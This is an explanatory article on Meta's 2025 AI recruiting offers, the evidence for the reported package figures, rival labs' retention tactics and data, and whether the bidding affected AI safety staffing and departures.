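# The 2025 AI talent war: Meta's nine-figure offers and their effect on safety hiring

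## What did Meta offer in 2025, and how reliable are the figures?

The AI talent war of 2025 was a contest among technology companies to hire the small number of researchers who know how to build the most capable AI models. It became public in June, when the press reported that Meta was offering some researchers at rival companies $100 million or more. Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple, Anthropic and several startups. The bidding matters for AI safety because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, also employ many of the people working to make those models safe, and because nonprofits, universities and governments hire from the same pool.

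The evidence for the figures is weak. Almost all of them come from unnamed sources, and the best known came from a competitor's chief executive.

### How Meta came to be bidding

Meta was struggling with Llama 4, the family of language models it released in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the models fell short of expectations, that critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures, and that the company repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest version. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba all did.

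Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took over the recruiting himself. Fortune (2025) reported that he kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounted that he met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. He also tried to buy whole companies, but Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, turned him down, and a bid for the search company Perplexity failed.

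Meta's largest single payment was a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, joined alongside a deal for the venture capital firm he had co-founded, though accounts differ on whether Meta bought the firm or invested in it. Neither deal counts as pay, although Meta made both partly to hire these men.

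On June 30 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff. The new division combined Meta's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab to develop its next generation of models. Wang would lead the division as chief AI officer, and Friedman would run products and applied research. Zuckerberg named eleven other hires: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the startup Sesame. By August Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, and it then froze hiring in the division, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CFO Dive summarized.

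### What goes into a package

A signing bonus is a payment for joining, separate from yearly pay. Equity is pay in company shares or rights to shares, so its value moves with the company's. Shares usually vest over several years, meaning the employee comes to own them in installments and normally loses any unvested shares by leaving early. Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonuses and equity. Reporters tend to quote it for the whole term of the deal, which makes it look very large beside an annual salary.

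Vesting also makes it expensive to hire from a successful rival. A researcher who quits OpenAI gives up any unvested shares there, and the new employer has to compensate for the loss. Meta's offers included such compensation, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If a recruit gives up $30 million in unvested shares to accept a $100 million package, the recruit gains $70 million, although the reported figure is $100 million.

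The technology writer M.G. Siegler points out in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses* that Meta had an advantage over OpenAI because its shares trade on a stock exchange. A recruit can sell Meta shares soon after they vest, while OpenAI's staff had to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can turn shares into cash.

### The reported offers

Most of the coverage draws on five sets of figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one, and WIRED, Bloomberg, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal each published one of the others. The table gives the offers as each original source described them.

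| Recipient | Amount and period | Origin and evidence | Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A lot of people" at OpenAI | $100 million signing bonuses, and more than that per year | Altman, on a podcast in June 2025 | None mentioned | Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far |
| At least ten OpenAI employees | Up to $300 million over four years, with over $100 million in the first | WIRED, from several people with direct knowledge | Mainly for leadership roles; some shares vest at once | No identified acceptance at $300 million; Meta called the report false |
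| Ruoming Pang, head of Apple's AI models team | More than $200 million over several years | Bloomberg, from people with knowledge of the packages | Performance targets, length of service, share price | Accepted |
| Matt Deitke, startup co-founder, first offer | About $125 million over four years | New York Times, from people familiar with the talks | Shares and cash | Refused |
| Matt Deitke, second offer | About $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first | New York Times | First-year sum was a maximum | Accepted |
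| Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Wall Street Journal, from people familiar with the matter | Top bonuses and extraordinary share performance | Refused; Meta disputed the account; Tulloch later joined on undisclosed pay |

None of these numbers comes from a contract, a company filing or the recruit concerned.

### Altman's claim and Meta's reply

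Altman told his brother Jack on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had started making giant offers to many of his staff, "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year." Taken literally, that means $100 million for joining and over $100 million a year afterwards, or more than $500 million across four years. No other report of offers to OpenAI staff comes near that. Siegler thinks it more likely that Altman meant pay exceeded $100 million including the signing bonus, or that he confused a bonus with a whole package.

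Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded at a company meeting on June 26, and his remarks leaked to The Verge. He said that Altman was "being dishonest", as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. According to Bosworth, Altman was implying that Meta made such offers to everybody, when it had "a small number of leadership roles" that commanded a premium. He also said that the money was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things", and that Altman was making counteroffers of his own.

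That falls well short of a denial, and it is unclear whether Bosworth accepted the number. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, another DeepLearning.AI article, cites a WIRED report that he told staff some new hires had received offers of $100 million in total compensation. But Siegler, working from The Verge's quotations, found that Bosworth had never specifically confirmed the figure.

Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, also disputed the claim, calling the $100 million sign-on "fake news". Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*, also reported that a commenter on X suggested Altman had given the figure to make anyone with a smaller offer feel cheated. Beyer replied that it had been "a brilliant move". His denial is good evidence that the three did not receive $100 million sign-on payments, but he did not say what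 Meta was paying them, and he was not speaking for the recruits hired to lead teams.

Altman and Bosworth both had reasons to shade the truth. Publicizing a huge number could make Meta's existing engineers resentful and lead its candidates to demand more, which suited Altman. Bosworth had to calm a room full of those engineers. According to Gerut, the median Meta employee other than Zuckerberg received $417,400 in total compensation in 2024, so $100 million is about 240 years of median pay.

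Reporting that does not depend on either man settles part of the argument. On June 10, a week before the podcast, the New York Times wrote that Meta had offered "seven- to nine-figure compensation packages" to dozens of researchers. The Journal reported on June 22 that Zuckerberg had offered $100 million packages to some people. At the end of the month the Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, said at least one formal offer to an OpenAI researcher had reached $100 million. Siegler collected these reports along with one from The Information, which described eight-figure cash signing bonuses on top of eight figures a year in equity. Those terms could add up to Altman's number, since a $20 million bonus and $20 million a year in shares make $100 million over four years.

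Meta very probably offered some researchers total compensation of $100 million or more. There is little evidence for a $100 million *signing bonus* beyond Altman's own statement, although the claim has been repeated often. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributed it to him, but one New York Times article at the end of June stated it as fact while describing $100 million "compensation packages" further down.

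Most offers were probably far below nine figures. *Meta's Multi-Million Dollar AI Offers*, published by ICT Frame, repeats an investor's account to TechCrunch of a researcher who turned down $18 million from Meta to join Thinking Machines. An offer described as "seven figures" could be as low as $1 million.

### The larger numbers

WIRED's report, which The Decoder (2025) summarized at the start of July, went further than the earlier ones. It said Meta had offered OpenAI staff up to $300 million over four years and had made at least ten such offers. WIRED cited multiple sources with direct knowledge, which is better evidence than a rival's remark. But "up to" describes the top of a range, so the offers were not necessarily all worth $300 million. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the statements were false and that people had "misrepresented" its packages "all over the place". *Meta Lures Talent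 With Sky-High Pay* counted ten recruits who had left OpenAI for Meta by then and noted that none had received a $300 million offer. The figure is best treated as a reported ceiling on offers, since Meta is not known to have paid it.

The evidence for Pang's case is firmer. Meta confirmed that it had hired him, as Shibu (2025) noted in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, although the sum came from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The same sources said that MSL packages consisted of a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, which were the largest part, and that much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service. Apple did not try to match the offer, according to TipRanks, which relayed the Bloomberg story.

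*AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a New York Times article syndicated by The Star, reports that Zuckerberg phoned Deitke, then 24, and Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash. Deitke chose to stay at his startup. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta raised the offer to about $250 million, with up to $100 million potentially payable in the first year. According to Spotmedia's retelling of the same article, Deitke asked his colleagues what to do, some told him to accept, and he did. This is probably the best-supported of the very large packages, because the account covers both offers, the timing of the payments and the result. However, it is one newspaper's reporting, and the many later versions, such as Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush*, repeat it without corroborating it.

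Tulloch's is the biggest figure and the easiest to misread. Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, wrote that Zuckerberg first tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. When she refused, he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees, and Tulloch was his main target. The offer could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Tulloch had earned top bonuses and Meta's shares had done extraordinarily well. Stone called that description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", and said that any package depended on the stock rising and that Meta had no interest in acquiring the startup. His point about the stock does little to rebut the Journal's report, which had stated the same condition.

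Tulloch rejected the offer but joined Meta a few months later. The terms of the eventual deal were undisclosed, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*, so it would be a mistake to record him as a $1.5 billion hire. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also misreports the figure by describing a package "that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion", when $1.5 billion was the best-case value of the entire offer.

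### From the headline to the money received

How much these packages pay each year depends on when the money arrives. A $300 million package over four years averages $75 million a year. If more than $100 million is paid in the first year, the other three average less than $67 million, and someone who left after twelve months would have collected over a third of the total. Deitke's $250 million averages $62.5 million a year, but if he received the full $100 million in the first year, the later years would average $50 million.

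Performance conditions and the share price matter at least as much. A hypothetical four-year package of $200 million could consist of a $20 million signing bonus, $5 million a year in salary and $160 million in shares that vest in equal yearly parts. Half of the shares depend on performance targets. As is usual, the company fixes the number of shares on the day of the grant.

Suppose the researcher misses the targets, leaves after two years, and sells the shares when Meta's price is a quarter lower than at the grant. The signing bonus and two years of salary come to $30 million. Two years of the unconditional shares, worth $40 million at the grant, sell for $30 million, so the researcher receives $60 million from a "$200 million" package. If the same person stays all four years, hits every target and sees the share price double, the total is $360 million. A reporter could truthfully describe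 the deal as worth $200 million or as worth up to $360 million, and the company could truthfully say that neither sum was guaranteed.

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites Bloomberg's reporting that share grants to the new hires could take longer than the usual four years to vest, and that Meta might vary payouts with its share price at the time. This seems to conflict with WIRED's account of shares that vest immediately. Different recruits may have negotiated different contracts, or one contract may have included both kinds of grant, but the published reports do not resolve the discrepancy.

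### Why Meta would pay so much

The simplest reason is that few people had done the work. Several of the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, the kind Meta lacked, and another had been a technical lead on Google's Gemini. Bosworth told CNBC on June 20 that the market was "setting a rate" for a level of talent unprecedented in his 20-year career, as quoted in the *Tech Trader* column in Barron's.

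Pay for such people had been rising for a decade. When OpenAI first tried to hire Tulloch in 2016, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. OpenAI's standard offer at the time was a $175,000 salary with a $125,000 bonus.

Meta probably also had to offer more than a lab with a stronger record would have. According to Jin and Hagey's sources, OpenAI researchers who turned Meta down believed their own company was closest to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) and did not want their work to serve a product funded mainly by advertising.

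Meta (2026) reported capital spending of $72.2 billion for 2025, much of it for data centers. If it had signed ten people at the full $300 million over four years, which nobody has shown it did, they would have cost $750 million a year, or about 1 percent of that spending. The pay is easy to justify if a handful of experienced people can make the machines even slightly more productive. This argument assumes that the recruits do make that difference and stay long enough to do so. It also shows only that Meta could afford to pay that much, not that it needed to.

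Meta already paid its senior officers roughly $100 million over four years. Siegler calculated that Bosworth had been receiving just under $24 million a year, nearly all of it in shares. Meta then began paying researchers similarly, and in some cases two or three times as much.

### What Meta's accounts add

Meta does not itemize its researchers' contracts in its results, but it does report total share-based pay. This rose 22 percent, from $16.7 billion in 2024 to $20.4 billion in 2025, while headcount grew by 6 percent. The quarterly pattern is consistent with the timing of the new recruits, nearly all of whom arrived from June onward. Share-based pay was 17 percent higher than a year earlier in the first nine months of 2025 and 38 percent higher in the last three.

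Meta (2025) told investors with its third-quarter results that employee compensation would be its second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, because it would have to pay people hired during 2025, "particularly AI talent", for a full year. Business Chief's *Meta's Profit Surge* (2026) reported that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, used the same words about the fourth quarter.

The $3.7 billion increase is solid evidence that the hiring was expensive, but it is not evidence for any individual figure. Fifty recruits at an average of $100 million over four years would cost about $1.25 billion a year. That is well within the increase, but so are many other combinations, including ordinary share grants to a larger workforce. Accounting rules make individual pay even harder to infer. A company generally spreads the cost of a share grant over the vesting period, based on the share price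 on the grant date, so the accounts don't reflect later changes in the value of a recruit's shares.

The gap between Meta's spending on computing and its spending on pay has since widened. In mid-2026 Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year, about double the 2025 figure. In the third quarter its total costs reached $51.6 billion, 68 percent more than a year before, and operating income fell by 37 percent, according to Meta (2026). The company had told investors in January that it expected most of the year's cost growth to come from infrastructure.

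## How did rival labs respond, and did the money keep people?

OpenAI lost more people to Meta than any other lab, and it made the most visible changes to its pay. Anthropic refused to bargain over individual offers. Google DeepMind already had contracts that delayed employees' moves to competitors.

### OpenAI's promise to staff

At the end of June 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff on Slack that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something." The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, which draws on WIRED's copy of the memo, reports that Chen and Altman were talking "around the clock" to people with offers and that the company was "recalibrating comp." Chen said he would fight to keep everyone, but not "at the price of fairness to others." Another executive warned that Meta would use OpenAI's week-long summer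 break to rush people into decisions while they were away from colleagues.

A few days later, Altman repeated the condition that any change in pay had to be fair and "not just for people who Meta happened to target", in a memo that Fortune (2025) quoted. He added that OpenAI's stock had more upside than Meta's, so his case for staying was partly about money.

### Why matching an offer is expensive

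Suppose a lab pays 50 researchers $2 million a year each, and Meta offers one of them $20 million. Matching the offer would cost an extra $18 million a year, which a large lab can afford. But the researcher would then earn ten times as much as colleagues who do similar work, and they would probably find out. Some would resent it, and others would conclude that they could get a raise by interviewing at Meta.

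The lab could close the gap by paying everyone $20 million, but that would add $900 million a year to its wage bill. Raising the other 49 to $5 million would cost $147 million on top of the original counteroffer and still leave a fourfold difference. Refusing to match costs nothing extra, but the lab may lose the researcher and any colleagues who follow, so refusing is cheapest for a lab whose staff mostly want to stay anyway.

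### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI offered bonuses to many employees, but they fell far short of Meta's best offers. In August 2025, the day before GPT-5 launched, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* that he cited "movement in the market". About 1,000 people qualified, roughly a third of the workforce, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. Top researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years.

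An award of $5 million over two years is $2.5 million a year, a tenth of the yearly average of a $100 million four-year package. It could help keep someone who was undecided, but it could not compete with Meta's top offers. The awards met Altman's fairness condition in that people without a Meta offer received them, although two-thirds of the staff got nothing.

OpenAI also changed its vesting rules. New employees in the industry usually wait twelve months before any of their shares vest. OpenAI halved that wait in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

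OpenAI's April change came before Meta's campaign, so it was not a response to it. A shorter wait for the first shares also does little to retain people, because those who quit in their first year give up less stock. It does make an offer more attractive, and OpenAI said it wanted new hires to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived.

All this added to pay costs that were already growing fast. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's stock-based pay rose more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion. The Journal reported that it was expected to reach $6 billion in 2025. Some of the increase must reflect a larger staff.

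By December, Chen was describing the defense as a success. *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he told a podcast Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and all of them had declined. He attributed this more to belief in OpenAI's research than to matching Meta's money. Chen also said that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and delivered it to candidates by hand, and that he himself had started taking restaurant soup to his own candidates. Chen had an obvious interest in giving this account, and his direct reports are a small, senior group. By then, OpenAI had lost several researchers who had worked on its reasoning models.

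### Anthropic's refusal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the *Big Technology Podcast* in July 2025 that Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level and does not negotiate it. He had told the whole company that it would not "compromise our compensation principles" to answer individual offers. He argued that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard" and hits your name, you should not earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague (transcript, The Singju Post). He thought a lab could really be hurt only if it panicked and treated its own people unfairly.

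The argument depends on the two colleagues being equally good. Zuckerberg worked from a list of people he had chosen, and if he chose well, some of them may have been worth far more to a lab than their colleagues. Even so, a company that pays extra only when someone gets an outside offer is rewarding the offer, and people Meta overlooked could fairly object.

Amodei also said that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies, and "not for lack of trying" on Meta's part. There is some reason to doubt that Meta tried hard. The Decoder wrote at the time that Anthropic was reportedly not a major target for Meta's recruiters, and only one of the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo came from there. It is also uncertain how large the offers were that Anthropic's staff refused. Burleigh (2025) used the figure of $100 million in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing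 Zuckerberg's $100 million*, but Amodei did not give a figure in that exchange, and Eastern Eye later described offers worth tens of millions.

Those who stayed were not necessarily giving up money. Anthropic was growing quickly, and its staff held shares that could become very valuable.

### DeepMind's waiting periods

DeepMind used non-compete clauses to stop some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid "garden leave", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. California law voids most such clauses, so they matter mainly for staff in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters.

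A waiting period avoids the fairness problem, because nobody earns more than a colleague. It also makes the researcher less attractive to a rival. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. But it can only delay someone determined to leave, and it may deter people who are considering joining. There is little public evidence on whether DeepMind also paid retention grants.

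### Retention rates across the labs

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through its own data platform. SignalFire (2025) measured the share of recruits who were still at each company at the end of their second year. It looked at 2023 and 2024, using public LinkedIn profiles, which people fill in themselves. Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn listing, so the Meta figure covers the whole company.

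SignalFire published these numbers in May 2025, before the press reported Meta's offers, so they are a baseline and cannot show how well any lab's response worked. Burleigh nevertheless cited Anthropic's 80 percent as a sign that Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers was working.

A newer dataset, also drawn from public information, comes from Zeki Data, a British data company that is not an investor. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) published Zeki's count of how many people each lab hired for every one who left.

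| Lab | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire, 2023–2024) | Hires per leaver (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026; about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

The number of people a lab hires for each one who leaves is a poor measure of retention, because a lab can raise it just by hiring more. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152 percent a year since 2022 at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI, compared with 27 percent at DeepMind.

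A rough correction is possible. If OpenAI gains 5.7 people for each one it loses, the net gain is 4.7 per leaver, so growth of 97 percent implies that leavers were about 21 percent of the staff at the start of the year. The same calculation gives about 7 percent for Anthropic. This mixes a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio for 2025, so the exact values are unreliable, but Anthropic seems to lose a much smaller share of its people.

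The ratio also depends heavily on which employees the analyst counts. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each hired engineers in general only two to three times as fast as they lost them. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) used the same data to report that two people joined Meta for every one who left, but cautioned that the startups were too small and young for a fair comparison.

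Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. So Meta was still attracting researchers a year after its hiring spree, though slightly fewer than Anthropic, which says it does not negotiate pay. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people left for reasons including cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Zeki's researchers also pointed to DeepMind's stricter rules on publishing research. The departure figures don't show how much of Anthropic's lead came from its pay policy, its mission or its rising share value.

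### How long Meta's recruits stayed

The first researchers left Meta's superintelligence team within two months of MSL's launch. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI after less than a month there, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta in April and then moved to the superintelligence team, left the same week, saying he wanted "a different kind of risk".

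Meta nearly lost a more important recruit, Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. He threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so, according to four people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. A Meta spokesman said Zhao had been a co-founder and leader of the lab from the start, which does not contradict the report.

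In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division. Those employees did not choose to leave, so the cuts don't show whether high pay retains staff.

The best-known departures came in 2026. Pang, whose package was reportedly worth more than $200 million, moved to OpenAI in February after about seven months. Jiahui Yu, one of the eleven in Zuckerberg's memo, announced in August that he was leaving after 14 months to found a company, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). 智东西 concluded that Zuckerberg's strategy of retaining people with enormous pay was failing.

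Tulloch followed on September 9, about eleven months after he arrived. A person briefed on the matter told Albergotti (2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*) that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant. He did not tell colleagues where he was going. Two days later the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would join Anthropic to make its models train and run more efficiently. The site was repeating another outlet's story, so his destination is less certain than his departure, but the account of his new job is specific and probably right.

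Meta was still hiring at the same time, and in late August it recruited Luke Metz, who had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Tulloch and others. Fried (2026) confirmed the move with a source familiar with it in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January, so Meta was his third lab in eight months, as The Next Web noted in *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Nobody has reported what Meta paid him or what he gave up. Under the old twelve-month wait he would have left OpenAI with no shares from his second stint, but the newer rules presumably let him keep some. A third co-founder, Barret Zoph, left OpenAI for Google the same month, according to the Journal report that 杨 (2026) relayed in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*.

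The known departures don't give a turnover rate, so they can't show whether MSL keeps its recruits better or worse than Meta keeps its other employees. Six of the people named (Verma, Knight, Agarwal, Pang, Yu and Tulloch) joined Meta in 2025 and left, and Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers by that August. That would be around a tenth, but reporters follow famous people and miss others, so the true share is probably higher. SignalFire's baseline implies that 36 percent of Meta's ordinary recruits leave within two years, which would be 18 people out of 50.

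### Whether Meta got what it paid for

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its intelligence index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick a year earlier. That score placed it between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 at release. Image and video models followed in July, then an agent that can send email and shop for its user. Yu, who led the multimodal work (images and sound as well as text), and Tulloch both left after their projects had shipped.

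So the spending probably helped Meta catch up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in July 2025 that a "mercenary" approach would fail but that "Llama will suck less", according to NDTV's *Broken Into Our Home*. At least the second prediction was right. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the recruits, because Meta was also buying far more computing power. Meta had not caught up completely, since in August 2026 it was still paying Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars a year for access to AI models, according to The Next Web.

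The money did less to make people stay. Pang left when most of his multi-year package had presumably not yet vested, so either OpenAI compensated him for the loss or he was willing to accept it.

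## What did the bidding do to safety teams and their incentives?

The three people named in reports of nine-figure offers, Pang, Deitke and Tulloch, were all capabilities researchers, who mainly work to make AI systems more powerful. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, two other Meta recruits, were also capabilities researchers and had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. None of the known recipients was a safety researcher, someone who mainly works to make AI systems behave as intended or to measure and reduce their dangers. Some of the OpenAI staff whom the press did not name may have been exceptions.

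Any damage to safety teams was therefore probably indirect. Higher pay could draw safety researchers into capabilities work, and more valuable shares could change what they were willing to say about their employers.

### The safety staff Meta hired

In July 2025, a few weeks after Meta invested in Scale AI, Summer Yue left Scale for MSL to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A year later her title was Director of Alignment and Risk. Her move did not take staff from the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

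In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the startup Virtue AI, along with other members of the team. Virtue AI made security tools for businesses, including software that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses and software that restrains them while they run. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, Li and Song would report to Friedman, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. The terms are not public. Meta's internal announcement was about keeping its products and agents safe as it shipped them to billions of people. That is useful safety work, but it differs from studying whether a future model might deceive its developers.

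Zuckerberg came closest to taking over a safety organization when he tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. After Sutskever refused, Meta hired the startup's chief executive and co-founder, Daniel Gross, a move that Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counted among the industry's notable defections. Gross was an entrepreneur and investor, so the startup lost a manager rather than a researcher. Its researchers are hard to classify as safety staff, because Sutskever founded the company to build superintelligence as well as to make it safe.

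### What safety posts pay

A senior safety post can pay a higher salary than a senior engineering post. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in August 2026 Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000.

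Over four years, $555,000 a year comes to $2.2 million, about 2 percent of a $100 million package. The true gap is smaller, because most of Meta's packages consisted of shares, while the $555,000 excludes an OpenAI equity grant of undisclosed size. Safety staff also gained something from the bidding, since OpenAI's special award of August 2025 covered them.

A large pay gap could still pull people from safety into capabilities work, because the two use many of the same skills. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines Lab, left the startup in July 2026. She said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Axios relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. That looks like a move from safety to capabilities, but there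 is no evidence that pay decided where she went next.

### Whether high pay drained safety teams

The sharpest documented fall in a lab's safety staff came well before Meta's campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained by that August, a loss of nearly half within months. This is one critic's count, although Goldman named ten of the people who had left.

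Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up." He complained of a chilling effect on research into AI's risks and said that OpenAI was marginalizing people focused on safety, but he could not speak for everyone who had left. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than humans, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

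Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI's loss was therefore not necessarily a loss to the field.

People who left labs in 2025 and 2026 gave similar kinds of reasons. The American Bazaar reported that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, was frustrated that OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish research critical of AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the "world is in peril" from several interconnected crises. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* adds that he was proud of his work and felt he had achieved what he wanted to. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, noted that he also cited organizational pressures. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week as Sharma left Anthropic, and according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*,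 she wrote in the New York Times that she left on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was the most widely read. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

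| Person | Work | Employer and date of leaving | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance | OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI was not ready for what it was building |
| Jan Leike | Superalignment | OpenAI, May 2024 | Disagreement over the company's priorities |
| Tom Cunningham | Economic research | OpenAI, September 2025 | Reluctance to publish critical research |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards research | Anthropic, February 2026 | Global crises and organizational pressures |
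| Zoë Hitzig | Research | OpenAI, February 2026 | Linked her exit to advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon | Training AI models | Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to build superintelligence |

None of the six said they left for a better offer. Sharma planned to study poetry and Coxon said he was leaving the industry, so neither was going to a higher bidder. Coxon was also a capabilities researcher at Anthropic, not a member of a safety team. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

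Public resignations are a biased sample, however, because someone who leaves in protest usually wants an audience, while someone who leaves for twice the pay has no reason to publish a letter about it. Counting them will therefore overstate how often people leave over disagreements and understate how often they leave for better offers.

Reorganizations also make losses of safety staff harder to measure, because counting by team name would include people who stayed and kept doing related work after their team closed. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after Leike resigned, and some of its remaining members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist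 and moved the others elsewhere in the company.

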